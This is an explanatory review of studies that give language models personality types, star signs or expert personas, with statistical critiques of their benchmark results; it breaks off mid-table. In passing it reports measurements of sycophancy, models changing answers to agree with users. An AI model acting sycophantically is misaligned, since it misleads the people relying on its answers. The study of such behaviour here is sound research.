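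These models had no particular personality prompt. In a second experiment, Han and colleagues told them to be agreeable and measured sycophancy, or told them to be self-regulated and measured risk-taking. They then tested how well the models' scores revealed whether the prompt had been there. For each standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness, the odds that the model had received the agreeable prompt rose by a factor of at least

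*e*^3.6 ≈ 37

For sycophancy, the factor was at most *e*^0.32 ≈ 1.4, and the effect was significant with only some of the three styles of prompt. The effect on risk-taking wasn't significant with any of them. So the prompts greatly changed the questionnaire answers but had little effect on what the models did.

This seems to contradict the results of the games, where personality prompts had large effects. Differences between the models tested can't fully explain the contradiction, because all four studies used GPT-4o. But Han and colleagues combined the results of 12 models, half of which had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a strong effect in one model could disappear in the average. They also tested only two behaviours with personality prompts, and they didn't test any reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

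The tasks probably matter too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreeable character can choose a move called "cooperate", and the prompt by Besta and colleagues reminds the model to act on its personality. It's much less obvious how many cards a self-regulated character should turn over. This doesn't explain the sycophancy result, though. Models given an agreeable character mostly didn't change their answers any more than usual, even though agreeing with people might seem to fit that character. Perhaps they took "agreeable" to mean kind, as in the Milgram experiment, or perhaps their training on moral questions was harder to override.

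### Can a judge recognise the type from a conversation?

If a type affects how a model talks, a reader should be able to work out the type from the conversation. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, tested this with two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. They also tested whether fine-tuning, extra training that changes a model's parameters, works better than a prompt.

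The fine-tuning data consisted of forum posts by people whose Myers-Briggs type was known and everyday dialogues that another program had labelled by type. Each model had two fine-tuned versions. The original and fine-tuned models each wrote 225 dialogues in which two characters discussed who should lead a meeting, planned the distribution of medical supplies or argued about masks in a supermarket. The prompt gave the current speaker's type, the scenario, the conversation so far and some brief rules, so it described the speaker's personality with little more than a label. Three LLM judges read each dialogue and guessed both speakers' types.

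| Dichotomy | Ministral, prompt only | Ministral, fine-tuned | Qwen, prompt only | Qwen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E/I | 60% | 45–46% | 53% | 43–46% |
| S/N | 62% | 50–52% | 60% | 53–55% |
| T/F | 82% | 73–74% | 79% | 76–78% |
| J/P | 76% | 63–69% | 73% | 67% |

The judges were better at recognising types from the original models than from the fine-tuned ones, and nearly all the differences were significant. T/F was again the clearest dichotomy, while guesses about E/I were hardly better than chance. If the letters were independent, the judges would get all four right for about 23% of the speakers in Ministral's original dialogues. That is more than the 6% expected by chance, but the judges would still get most speakers' types wrong.

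Krabbe and Shi point out that forum posts aren't dialogues, which may explain why the fine-tuning didn't help. Some of the forum style evidently carried over. One character ended a conversation with "Love you lots!" after telling the other person to stop making excuses. Another possible reason is that real INTJs don't always sound like the stereotype. A model trained on their posts might become more like them and therefore harder for a judge to recognise.

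The judges are a weak point because they didn't agree reliably. Krabbe and Shi measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.8, and the judges' final verdicts never reached it. On sensing versus intuition (S/N), agreement was between 0.02 and 0.16. For example, one speaker said that six months earlier they wouldn't have believed everyone would have to wear masks. Two judges called this intuitive because it was hypothetical, and the third called it sensing because it was about masks.

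An LLM judge can fail to recognise extraversion even when the difference looks obvious. Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025), in *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, had GPT-4o mini play an introverted and an extraverted expert on Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach". The extravert gave longer answers and used emojis in every conversation. The judge, a Gemini model, still classified most answers from both experts as introverted, often because they were detailed or analytical. It seems to have mistaken expertise for introversion. Besta and colleagues also used an LLM judge to evaluate their stories, though it's probably easier to tell whether a story is emotional than whether its author is an introvert.

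Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic about training in an earlier paper, *Machine Mindset*. They fine-tuned models for all sixteen types in English and Chinese. They had ChatGPT write two answers to each of a large set of ordinary instructions, one for each side of a dichotomy. They also trained the models on questions and answers about the models' own personality. Finally, they used pairs of answers to teach a model to prefer, say, the feeling answer over the thinking one. They claimed that their models internalised the types and were more stable than prompted ones.

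There is little evidence for this. Cui and colleagues mainly present questionnaire results and sample conversations, and they don't measure how their method compares with a prompt. A model trained to describe itself as an INFP should score as one on a questionnaire, so the result is as circular as it is for prompts. The researchers say the questionnaire isn't definitive. Their training data might still have produced more recognisable characters than forum posts would, because ChatGPT wrote it to fit the stereotypes. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model.

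### Does the same prompt work in different settings?

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave a model the same Big Five prompts in four kinds of conversation. (This is a different Han from the one behind *The Personality Illusion*.) The model answered friendly questions, argued with a seller about a refund, decided which of five artworks to save from a fire, and comforted someone who was upset. Its partner was always a model with no personality prompt. The researchers don't name the model, which makes the results harder to compare with others.

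An LLM judge detected clear differences between high and low levels of each trait in the friendly chat and the art task, but weaker ones in the refund dispute and the comforting conversation. The prompts also affected outcomes, with highly agreeable buyers giving up more than 40% of the refund they wanted and disagreeable ones less than 10%.

| Trait | Agreement in the refund dispute (high / low) | Agreement in the art task (high / low) |
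|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20% / 0% | 90% / 70% |
| Extraversion | 10% / 20% | 80% / 40% |
| Neuroticism | 0% / 10% | 90% / 30% |

Every percentage is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per condition. If so, the difference for extraversion in the refund dispute is a single conversation. The neuroticism result in the art task is more surprising, since anxious characters reached agreement three times as often as calm ones. Maybe they gave in more easily, though their rankings also fluctuated more.

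Han and colleagues argue that the variation between settings resembles human behaviour. People are also more talkative at parties than at funerals, and psychologists don't conclude that they have no personality. This is a reasonable point, but the variation may have a simpler explanation. Almost any character would speak gently to someone who had just failed an exam, so that conversation leaves less room for differences to appear. To show that a model adapts as people do, you would have to compare it with people in the same four settings.

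The difference between settings may also depend on how you measure it. Highly agreeable characters scored about 10.3 for positive emotional words and disagreeable ones about 4.6, with nearly identical figures in all four settings. The judge knew the setting and may have made allowances for it. But a separate program given only the text also found the clearest differences in the friendly chat, so the judge's allowances can't fully explain the difference between settings.

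### Does the personality last?

A persona can fade once the model has something else to read. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024), an older study, used GPT-3.5 to play a "creative" character who was extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open, and an "analytical" one with the opposite traits. Each character wrote personal stories, and a simple program correctly identified the author 98.5% of the time from how often different categories of words appeared.

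The characters then wrote stories after each had read one by the other. This hid much of the difference between them, and the program's accuracy fell to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The creative character changed its style more than the analytical one, possibly because its prompt told it to be open to experience.

After writing a story, the creative character answered the questionnaire much as before, but the analytical one scored higher on all five traits, even if it had read nothing by its partner. Reading the partner's story first made the increase smaller. So the model's own writing can also weaken a persona.

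This experiment involved only one exchange, and a long conversation adds far more text. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which persona effects often weakened over long interactions. Developers can work around this by repeating the persona prompt. Krabbe and Shi restated the speaker's type every turn, and Besta and colleagues put the personality prompt at the top of each request for a message or move, so their results don't show how long a type would last if a user mentioned it once and then chatted for an hour.

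## Does a personality type make a model better at its task?

There is no good evidence that giving a model a Myers-Briggs type makes it better at tasks with a right answer, such as writing a program that works. On tasks that a judge scores for style, a type can change the score because it changes how the model writes. Models given a feeling type write more emotional stories, which helps if the judge wants emotion. The type that scores highest for a job may not be better than the others, because if you try sixteen types, one will come first even if they are all equally good.

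### Do some types get more answers right?

Besta and colleagues saw little difference between types on standard benchmarks, including BIG-Bench, a large collection of language and reasoning tasks. They suspect that personality has little effect on answers to questions about facts and logic, but they don't publish scores for each type, so readers can't check how small the differences were. Their appendix only compares ways for a team of agents with assigned personality types to reach a decision, on tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Agents that wrote down their own views before a discussion did better than agents that didn't, but only about as well as agents that voted without talking.

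In *Personality-Guided Code Generation Using Large Language Models*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) had Qwen-Long, a 2024 model, attempt 427 beginners' Python problems as each of the sixteen types. A program passed only if it gave the correct output in every test. Pass rates ranged from 65.7% for ENTP to 68.4% for ISFP. The model also scored 68.4% with no type, so none of the types improved its score.

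### How well does the best of sixteen do by luck?

Suppose that sixteen agents are equally good and each would get 70% of all possible questions right. You test them on 500 questions. Some agents will happen to get questions that suit them, so their scores will vary around 70% with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.020

or about 2 percentage points. If you draw sixteen numbers at random from a bell curve, the largest is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the middle. The best of the sixteen agents will therefore beat their average by about

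1.77 × 2.05 ≈ 3.6 points

even though it is no better than the others. The worst will be about as far below the average, which leaves a gap of 7 points between the "best" and "worst" types. An untyped model that is just as good will also trail the winner by 3.6 points on average.

This assumes that the agents' errors are independent, as they would be if each agent answered a different random set of questions. In practice, researchers give all the agents the same questions, and an easy set raises every score together. If two agents' results on the same questions have a correlation of *ρ*, the winner's lucky lead shrinks to

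3.6 × √(1 − *ρ*)

| Correlation between agents | Average lead of the best of sixteen |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 points |
| 0.5 | 2.6 points |
| 0.8 | 1.6 points |
| 0.95 | 0.8 points |

Guo and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the correlation. The INTJ and the ISTJ each solved 66.6% of the problems. Both solved 62.1%, and each solved another 4.5% that the other didn't. The correlation is

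(0.621 − 0.666²) / (0.666 × 0.334) ≈ 0.80

If all sixteen agents were equally good, you would expect the best to beat the average by about 1.8 points, given 427 problems and a correlation of 0.80. The ISFP beat it by 1.0, so the scores are closer together than luck alone would typically make them. However, the correlation comes from only one pair of types.

Guo and colleagues take the problems that only one of the two types solved as a sign that the types have complementary strengths. But a model that picks its words with some randomness will also solve a slightly different set of problems if you run the same prompt twice. They would need to compare two runs of the INTJ prompt to tell whether the difference comes from the personality types or from this randomness.

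The best way to rule out luck is a held-out test. You pick the winning type on one set of questions, then compare only that type with the untyped model on new questions. On average, only a real lead will remain. Even this test needs many questions. With 500 new ones and a correlation of 0.8, the difference between two equally good agents has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the test could easily miss a real advantage of 1 point.

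### Does it help to choose a type for each problem?

Guo and colleagues got much better results when they varied the type from problem to problem. GPT-4o read each problem, chose a personality type for a programmer who would suit it and wrote a detailed description of that person. With these descriptions, Qwen-Long's pass rate rose from 68.4% to 80.8%. Across seven models and four sets of problems, the pass rate improved in 23 of the 28 combinations. They credit this to matching personalities to tasks and to the diversity of the personalities.

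The types can't explain most of the gain. GPT-4o mainly chose INTJ and ISTJ. Qwen-Long solved 71.1% of the problems with at least one of those two types, so even choosing the better one for every problem would give a score well below 80.8%. When the researchers replaced the tailored descriptions with a standard one for each type, Qwen-Long scored 65.5%.

Maybe the tailored descriptions helped because they contained advice about the problem. In the printed example, GPT-4o explains why an INTJ would be good at writing a particular function, and mentions breaking the problem into parts, optimising the code and testing it thoroughly. You could give a model the same advice without mentioning personality.

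However, the labels also helped when GPT-4o chose one for each problem and the prompt left out the description. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 69.3% to 80.1%. It's hard to see how a four-letter code, usually one of the same two, could give a model so much information about a problem. A useful control would be to shuffle the types so that each problem gets the one GPT-4o chose for another. If the scores stayed high, the match between type and problem wouldn't matter.

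The gain also depended on the set of problems. Averaged over the seven models, it was 9.5 points on the original beginners' set but only 3.5 points on MBPP+, a version with corrected problems and many more tests. On another set, HumanEval+, the average score fell by half a point. Some of the large gain on the original set may therefore come from how the models handled badly written problems.

### What did ChargeBD find?

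In *ChargeBD*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a battery-engineering system meant to match personality types to technical work. They started with redox flow batteries, which store energy in liquids and are meant for power grids, and built a benchmark of 500 energy-storage tasks. DeepSeek-V3-Plus did every task as each of the sixteen types. Each answer was scored out of 100, with knowledge weighted at 30%, logic at 40% and innovation at 30%.

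| What was scored | Highest type | Lowest type |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | ENTP, 93.0 | ESFJ, 85.0 |
| Material design | INTJ, 92.5 | INFP and ISFP, 85.0 |
| Theoretical modelling | INTP, 94.2 | ESFP, 86.5 |
| Logical completeness | ISTJ, 93.5 | ESFP, 86.2 |
| Professional accuracy | ISTJ, 94.2 | INFP and ESFP, 85.8 |
| Safety analysis | ISTJ, 93.8 | ENTP and ESFP, 86.8 |
| Overall | ISTJ, 90.7 | ESFP, 86.4 |

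Different types also did best on different groups of tasks. Intuitive thinking types had an advantage in materials research and system modelling, while types whose prompts emphasised structure and attention to risk did better in safety analysis.

Huang and colleagues compared the types with the same model prompted as a senior energy-storage expert without a type, but they don't print the plain expert's overall score. They say that the INTP beat it by 2.0 points and the INTJ by 1.7, which would put its score at 87.4 or 88.7, depending on which type you subtract from. Eleven types beat the plain expert if it scored 87.4, but only six did if it scored 88.7, and the other ten then made the answers worse. The two reported gains may come from a different set of tasks than the overall scores.

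Could the differences between types be luck? The formula for right and wrong answers doesn't apply here, because these are graded scores. What matters is how much an agent's score varies from task to task. The INTJ averaged 90.4, with 14% of its scores below 85 and 64% below 93, which suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 6 points. The standard error over 500 tasks is then

6 / √500 ≈ 0.27

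and the best of sixteen equal agents would lead the average by less than half a point. The ISTJ led it by 2.2 points. So the overall gap between the types is too big to blame on the choice of tasks, though the order of the top three (90.7, 90.4 and 90.4) means little.

The results for separate groups of tasks are much less reliable. Each group has 100 tasks, and Huang and colleagues report that only three to five types gained more than half a point in any group. If no type were really better or worse than the plain expert, and two agents' scores on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, about three of the sixteen types would still appear to gain that much by chance.

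A real difference in scores also might not reflect a difference in engineering ability. Huang and colleagues don't say who or what graded the answers. A prompt that asks for careful, structured work may produce answers that look more complete, and one that asks for originality may produce answers that look more innovative. Each type also had only one prompt. A reworded ISTJ prompt might score a point higher or lower, and adding more tasks wouldn't reveal this.

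Huang and colleagues then built teams by choosing agents to suit each task. On a validation set of 100 tasks, these teams scored 95.3, compared with 94.8 for a fixed team of four (INTJ, INTP, ISTJ and ENTJ) and 90.4 for the INTJ alone. The chosen teams averaged 2.6 agents and used about half as much text as the fixed team, so choosing agents may well save money. But the researchers don't say whether they kept the validation tasks separate from those used to measure each type's strengths, so the scores may not come from a held-out test. They also didn't try a team of agents without personality types, which might improve answers just by reviewing each other's drafts.

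The published method for choosing the agents also has a problem. It multiplies each type's six skill scores by the task's need for each skill, adds up the results and selects every type that reaches 100. All sixteen types reach 100 for any task that is at least half about safety. The method then keeps the top six, but none of the reported teams has more than four agents, so the software presumably doesn't follow the printed formula.

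### When does personality matter in a team?

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, changed the agents' agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to the T/F scale. They told every agent in a team that it was "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on, and compared these teams with ordinary ones on three kinds of task:

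- three agents wrote a computer game together
- five agents came up with a research idea
- a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a product

For the first two, an LLM judge counted the milestones the team reached. For the third, the researchers counted how often the agents made a deal. The table shows the results for ordinary teams, then for disagreeable ones.

| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Deals made |
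|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

(Keluskar and colleagues also give 40% for Claude's ordinary deals and 12.1 for DeepSeek's ordinary coding milestones, without explaining the differences.)

The tone changed a lot in the coding teams. One Claude agent called another an "incompetent fool", but the team reached as many milestones as before. Only Grok-3 got significantly worse at coding. In the research task, three of the four models did much worse. Keluskar and colleagues argue that rudeness does less harm to coding because a program has to follow strict rules however the agents discuss it. A research idea depends more on agents accepting and building on each other's suggestions.

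That is plausible, but the evidence that coding is unaffected is fairly weak. The study used only five coding tasks, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek both reached fewer milestones when disagreeable. For GPT-4o, the confidence interval runs from a small improvement to a large decline. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the code's quality from 1 to 5 and found no significant drop. But GPT-4o's ordinary teams already got the lowest rating every time, so its disagreeable teams couldn't score any lower.

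Some of the damage came from the insulting adjectives. Keluskar and colleagues tried a politer version, which described the agents as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. GPT-4o's research milestones recovered to 8.9, while DeepSeek's only reached 6.1. The agents made deals in 7% to 16% of negotiations, still well below the ordinary rates. The politer version is probably a better guide to how a "thinking" type would affect a team, since Myers-Briggs descriptions don't tell anyone to be unkind. A low rate of deals isn't always a failure, because a buyer can be right to walk away from a bad price.

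Making agents more agreeable than usual had little effect except in bargaining, where GPT-4o and Claude made about twice as many deals. In coding, changing conscientiousness or openness did not significantly affect the milestones.

The agents in each of these teams all had the same personality. To test a mixture, the researchers put one disagreeable agent into an otherwise ordinary team, as the first, second or third member. They recommend putting it first, where it usually did less harm. With GPT-4o, a research team reached 9.7 milestones when the disagreeable agent came first and 4.2 when it came second. But across three models, two tasks and three positions, none of the 18 mixed teams beat the ordinary team in the same table. Some did worse than a team of only disagreeable agents, which is odd and may just be noise. The researchers call this experiment a pilot, and it doesn't support the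 idea that mixing personalities improves a team's results.

### Does it help to call the model an expert?

A more common persona prompt, "You are an expert in biology," should be more likely to help than a personality type because it names a relevant skill. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues (not the team behind the BaZi benchmark) found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

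Newer results are mixed. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert prompts improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B benefited most, improving on 37% of the tasks when the prompt named a fairly narrow field that suited the question, such as ancient history, and never getting significantly worse. But Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks when prompted as a very narrow expert, twice as many as it improved on.

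Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models details that should have made no difference, such as a name or a favourite colour. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. They judged each model by the worst of twelve names or six colours, so some of the drops could be due to chance, just as some of the gains could be when only the best of sixteen types is reported. But a separate analysis found that names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. If "Your favorite color is green" can change a maths score, a difference between the scores of an INTJ and an ISFP may have nothing to do with personality.

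Hu and colleagues found more harm from expert prompts. They matched each task with a suitable expert and tested factual knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They also had an LLM judge score the quality of written answers out of 10, and measured how often the models refused harmful requests.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Written answers | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60% → 67% |
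| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 53% → 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 86% → 87% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0% → 0% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0% → 0% |

Exam accuracy fell for every model. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. In their example, Mistral 7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematician.

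The researchers also conclude that expert personas improve style, format and safety. The personas clearly improved refusals in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but the evidence on style is much weaker. Llama's written answers improved slightly, while Mistral's got worse in all eight categories, including creative writing and role-play. In the two R1 models, which reason before they answer, almost any persona improved the scores for reasoning and coding, whether or not it suited the task. The researchers think the extra text mattered more than the expertise.

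Something other than lost knowledge probably caused part of Llama's 22-point drop on the exam. On the social science questions, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The expert prompt may have led it to answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

Both studies included Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain why they disagree. Prompt length may be part of the reason. Luz de Araujo and colleagues described each expert in a single sentence, whereas Hu and colleagues also used detailed descriptions and found that these hurt performance more. In Hu and colleagues' most detailed analysis of the exam, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest.

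## What happens when a model is given a star sign?

A model can act out a star sign if the prompt describes the sign's supposed character, but there is little evidence that the sign's name alone has much effect. Evidence of any kind is scarce. Two of the projects below are by hobbyists, and the most relevant academic study included star signs only because they shouldn't matter.

### Do twelve zodiac agents make different decisions?

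For *AI Agents with Zodiac Personalities*, a January 2026 project, Batür Yılmaz (who posts as arbayi) created twelve agents, each with the traits commonly attributed to one star sign. All of them ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and answered the same ten yes-or-no dilemmas. The Sagittarius and Aquarius agents chose action 90% of the time, while the Cancer and Taurus agents chose caution 90% of the time.

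Could this be luck? If an agent tossed a coin for each dilemma, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sets of answers. Eleven of them contain at least nine choices of action, and another eleven contain at least nine choices of caution, so the probability of such a lopsided result is

(11 + 11) / 1,024 ≈ 2.1%

for any one agent. Twelve coin-tossing agents would include four or more like this only about once in 11,000 experiments. A coin is a crude comparison, because the model may lean towards action or caution whatever its character. But a shared lean would push all the agents the same way, and these four went in opposite directions. Sagittarius and Cancer must have disagreed on at least eight of the ten dilemmas.

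All twelve agents refused a marriage ultimatum. Depending on whether refusing counted as caution or action, it was either the only cautious choice that Sagittarius and Aquarius made or the only bold choice that Cancer and Taurus made. Either way, the Gemini model probably gives this answer in almost any character, which you could check by asking it the same question without a character.

*Show HN* (2026), a short write-up of the project, recommends it for its method, in which only the persona changes between agents. It also says the persona predictably shifts decisions about things like loyalty, risk and conflict. "Predictably" is a bit strong for ten questions. If an agent chooses to act in nine of the ten dilemmas, the 95% confidence interval for how often it would do so in similar dilemmas runs from 56% to almost 100%.

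The bigger limitation is that the prompts spelled out the traits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Gemini follows character descriptions, but it doesn't test how Gemini responds to a star sign alone.

### Does the name of a sign have any effect?

Models seem able to describe the stereotypes of the signs. In an example from *Knowing When to Critique* (2025), a model describes Libras as diplomatic, sociable, fair-minded and sometimes indecisive, then adds that astrology lacks scientific validation. But a model that can describe a stereotype may not act on it. In 2024, Mistral could describe the Myers-Briggs types but still gave the same test result for all sixteen.

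The closest thing to a test of bare star signs is by Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* They tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rate the offensiveness and politeness of texts differently if a prompt gave them an age, race, gender, job and education. For comparison, they used a placebo prompt with random details that shouldn't affect the ratings: a height, a star sign, a house number, something the model enjoyed and a favourite colour.

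They then measured how far each rating was from the one the model gave as "a person of any gender, any race, any age". The ratings had five levels, and a distance of 1 is a move of one level, such as from "slightly offensive" to "moderately offensive". The table shows the lowest and highest average distance within each group of details.

| Detail | Offensiveness, GPT-4o | Offensiveness, Claude | Politeness, GPT-4o | Politeness, Claude |
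|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 star signs | 0.21–0.29 | 0.17–0.27 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.17–0.20 |
| 10 house numbers | 0.22–0.27 | 0.18–0.23 | 0.25–0.28 | 0.17–0.20 |
| 11 favourite colours | 0.21–0.27 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.23–0.28 | 0.16–0.21 |
| 8 heights | 0.20–0.28 | 0.19–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.18–0.20 |

Schäfer and colleagues saw no notable differences between individual signs. For politeness, the signs varied no more than the house numbers did. They varied somewhat more for offensiveness, but each sign had only about 375 ratings. If every rating either stayed the same or moved by one point, you would expect chance alone to produce a gap of about 0.07 between the highest and lowest of the twelve signs. The actual gaps were 0.08 and 0.10.

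Cancer had the largest distance for offensiveness in both models. This could be because astrologers consider Cancers sensitive, because the word also names a disease, or because Cancer happened to get texts that were hard to rate. Its distances for politeness were unremarkable.

This doesn't quite show that signs have no effect, because the distances ignore direction. If Scorpio made the model harsher and Libra made it more lenient by the same amount, the two signs would get the same score. Each sign also came with four other details that could have masked its effect, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. Rating a text for politeness also gives the model little chance to show a trait like Scorpio's supposed secretiveness.

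The study shows why comparing a sign with no persona isn't enough. Placebo details, such as a house number, moved GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by about 0.24 points on average, while real demographic details moved them by 0.19. Someone who tested only "You are a Scorpio" against an empty prompt might find a difference and credit it to Scorpio, even though a placebo detail would have had the same effect.

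### Do zodiac characters make better reviewers?

In *zodiac-skills*, the programmer Sidharth Arora turned the twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac, which correspond to birth years, into reviewers for Claude and other AI tools. Each animal is a text file of instructions meant to correct a bad habit of AI models. The Monkey, for example, counters their tendency to agree with the user, and the Snake cuts unnecessary features from a plan.

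The Monkey has nine named techniques, such as imagining that part of a system is gone and asking what would change. It has to use different techniques for different findings and end each finding with a yes-or-no verdict. It also has to say where it looked before claiming something is missing. Arora added this rule after the Monkey wrongly reported three times that darktable, a photo editor, had no security practices. Such false claims then fell to almost zero.

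Arora spent weeks on the Monkey's personality and reports that it "didn't change the output at all", whereas the working rules did. This is believable, because a rule like "say where you looked" specifies exactly what a model should do, and a mischievous temperament doesn't. It is also a surprising admission from the inventor of twelve zodiac characters. But Arora gives no scores for the Monkey with and without its personality, so this is one user's impression.

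Some evidence suggests that the animal prompts as a whole are useful. Arora compared them with an ordinary prompt that told the same model to be a critical senior policy analyst. The animals found ten things that the analyst missed, and missed five that the analyst found. But each animal has to produce at least five findings, so using several gives the model more chances to find something. In a separate test on the EU's AI Act, published experts had confirmed 17 of the animals' 40 findings and contradicted none, by Arora's own count, leaving 23 unconfirmed.

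Arora gave the animals jobs based on faults in AI answers, so none of this tests what models know about the Chinese zodiac. A fairer test of the characters would be to give the same rules to reviewers called A to L.

### Can BaZi help a model predict people's lives?

Zheng and colleagues' BaZi system, which turns a person's birth details into a long character description, seems to have much stronger evidence behind it. To test it, they collected the birth details of 50 well-known people from the astrology website astro.com. Another model, Qwen, looked up the people's biographies and wrote 488 multiple-choice questions about their wealth, health, family, careers and relationships. The models being tested had to answer from the birth details without being told the person's name.

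The researchers compared their system with models that received a BaZi chart but no help interpreting it. They also repeated both tests after replacing each person's birthday with someone else's.

| Model | Chart only, real birthday | Chart only, wrong birthday | BaZi system, real birthday | BaZi system, wrong birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3% | 42.5% | 51.2% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.2% | 42.1% | 47.1% | 35.5% |
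| GPT-5 mini | 34.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% | 30.0% |

Zheng and colleagues report gains of up to 62.6% and a drop of up to 45.7% with the wrong birthdays. These are relative changes. GPT-5 mini gained 21 percentage points from the BaZi system and lost 25 when it got the wrong birthdays. (Their figure of 6.6% for Gemini's gain doesn't match its scores, which give 11.6%.)

Even with a wrong birthday and no help, the models did better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The questions must therefore contain clues. For instance, if one option is a common career for a famous person and another is an odd one, a model can guess well without any birth details.

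That doesn't explain why the BaZi system did worse with the wrong birthdays, and the drop is too large to be luck. Zheng and colleagues conclude that their system really uses BaZi theory. A simpler possibility is that the models recognised some of the people. The subject of their case study is Sergey Brin, the co-founder of Google. A model trained on his biography could connect his date and place of birth with him and answer questions about his wealth without using the Heavenly Stems. It would lose this advantage if it were given somebody else's birthday. The shuffled birthdays therefore can't distinguish astrology from recognition, because either could produce a drop.

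The best objection to the idea that the models recognised celebrities is that those given only a chart did no worse when the birthdays were wrong, possibly because eight Chinese characters are much harder to connect with a person than a date and a city. Zheng and colleagues don't make clear whether these models also saw the date. The BaZi system also works through several steps, which gives a model more opportunity to work out who the person is.

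Ordinary facts about birth are a less likely explanation, though that depends on how the researchers did the shuffling. A person's sex, country and year of birth give some clue to their likely career and family. In one description of the experiment, only the birthday changed, so the sex and birthplace stayed correct. Most of the people were born around 1940, so even a wrong birthday would usually give about the right generation. Season of birth affects health and schooling slightly, but not enough to plausibly add 25 points. Elsewhere, though, Zheng and colleagues say they randomised which questions went with which person. That would have made the sex and country wrong too, and could explain part of the drop.

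A better control would give the model the right birth date with somebody else's chart, and then the right chart with somebody else's birth date. If accuracy depends on the date, the model is probably recognising people. If it depends on the chart, that would be some evidence for BaZi. Using people who aren't famous would also help.

Zheng and colleagues also tried their system on questions from a 2024 fortune-telling championship in Hong Kong. It got 60% right, equal to the third-placed human. This run used two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, so the answers might already have been in their training data. A wrong-birthday control would have been useful here too. (Some of the researchers work for MirrorAI, the company that funded the project.)

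Newer models know the rules of BaZi well but are worse at applying them to people. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested six models, including Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 2,492 multiple-choice questions. The models got 71% to 86% of the questions about theory right, but only 52% to 62% of those about particular charts. They did fairly well on personality (76% on average) and badly on careers (37%) and family relations (38%).

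When given questions about charts, all six models did better on those about what BaZi theory implies than on those about what, according to the source, happened to the person.

| Model | What BaZi theory implies | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 65% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63% | 46% |
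| MiniMax-M3 | 57% | 45% |

You would expect this if models had learned what BaZi practitioners believe and the beliefs didn't predict much. But the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so it isn't proof. The scores for real events are still well above 25%, but nearly all the questions about charts come from four books, whose authors presumably chose cases that fit the theory. A language model also wrote and checked the answer key. Li and Huang say their benchmark doesn't measure whether BaZi predictions come true.

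*Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (2026) avoids the problem of recognition by using made-up charts. These can show whether a model applies the rules correctly, but the readings can't be compared with a real person's life. The paper warns that a more accurate chart can make a reading look more authoritative, and recommends that apps tell users not to base decisions about health, money or relationships on their readings.

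Zheng and colleagues' main test is about what happened to a person, but a persona prompt needs to change how a model talks and acts. A model could therefore predict lives perfectly without being good at playing characters.

### How could you test a star sign properly?

No published study seems to have separated a sign's name from its description. It wouldn't be hard to do. You could give one model a large set of dilemmas like Yılmaz's, with each of these prompts:

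| Prompt | Example | What it would show |
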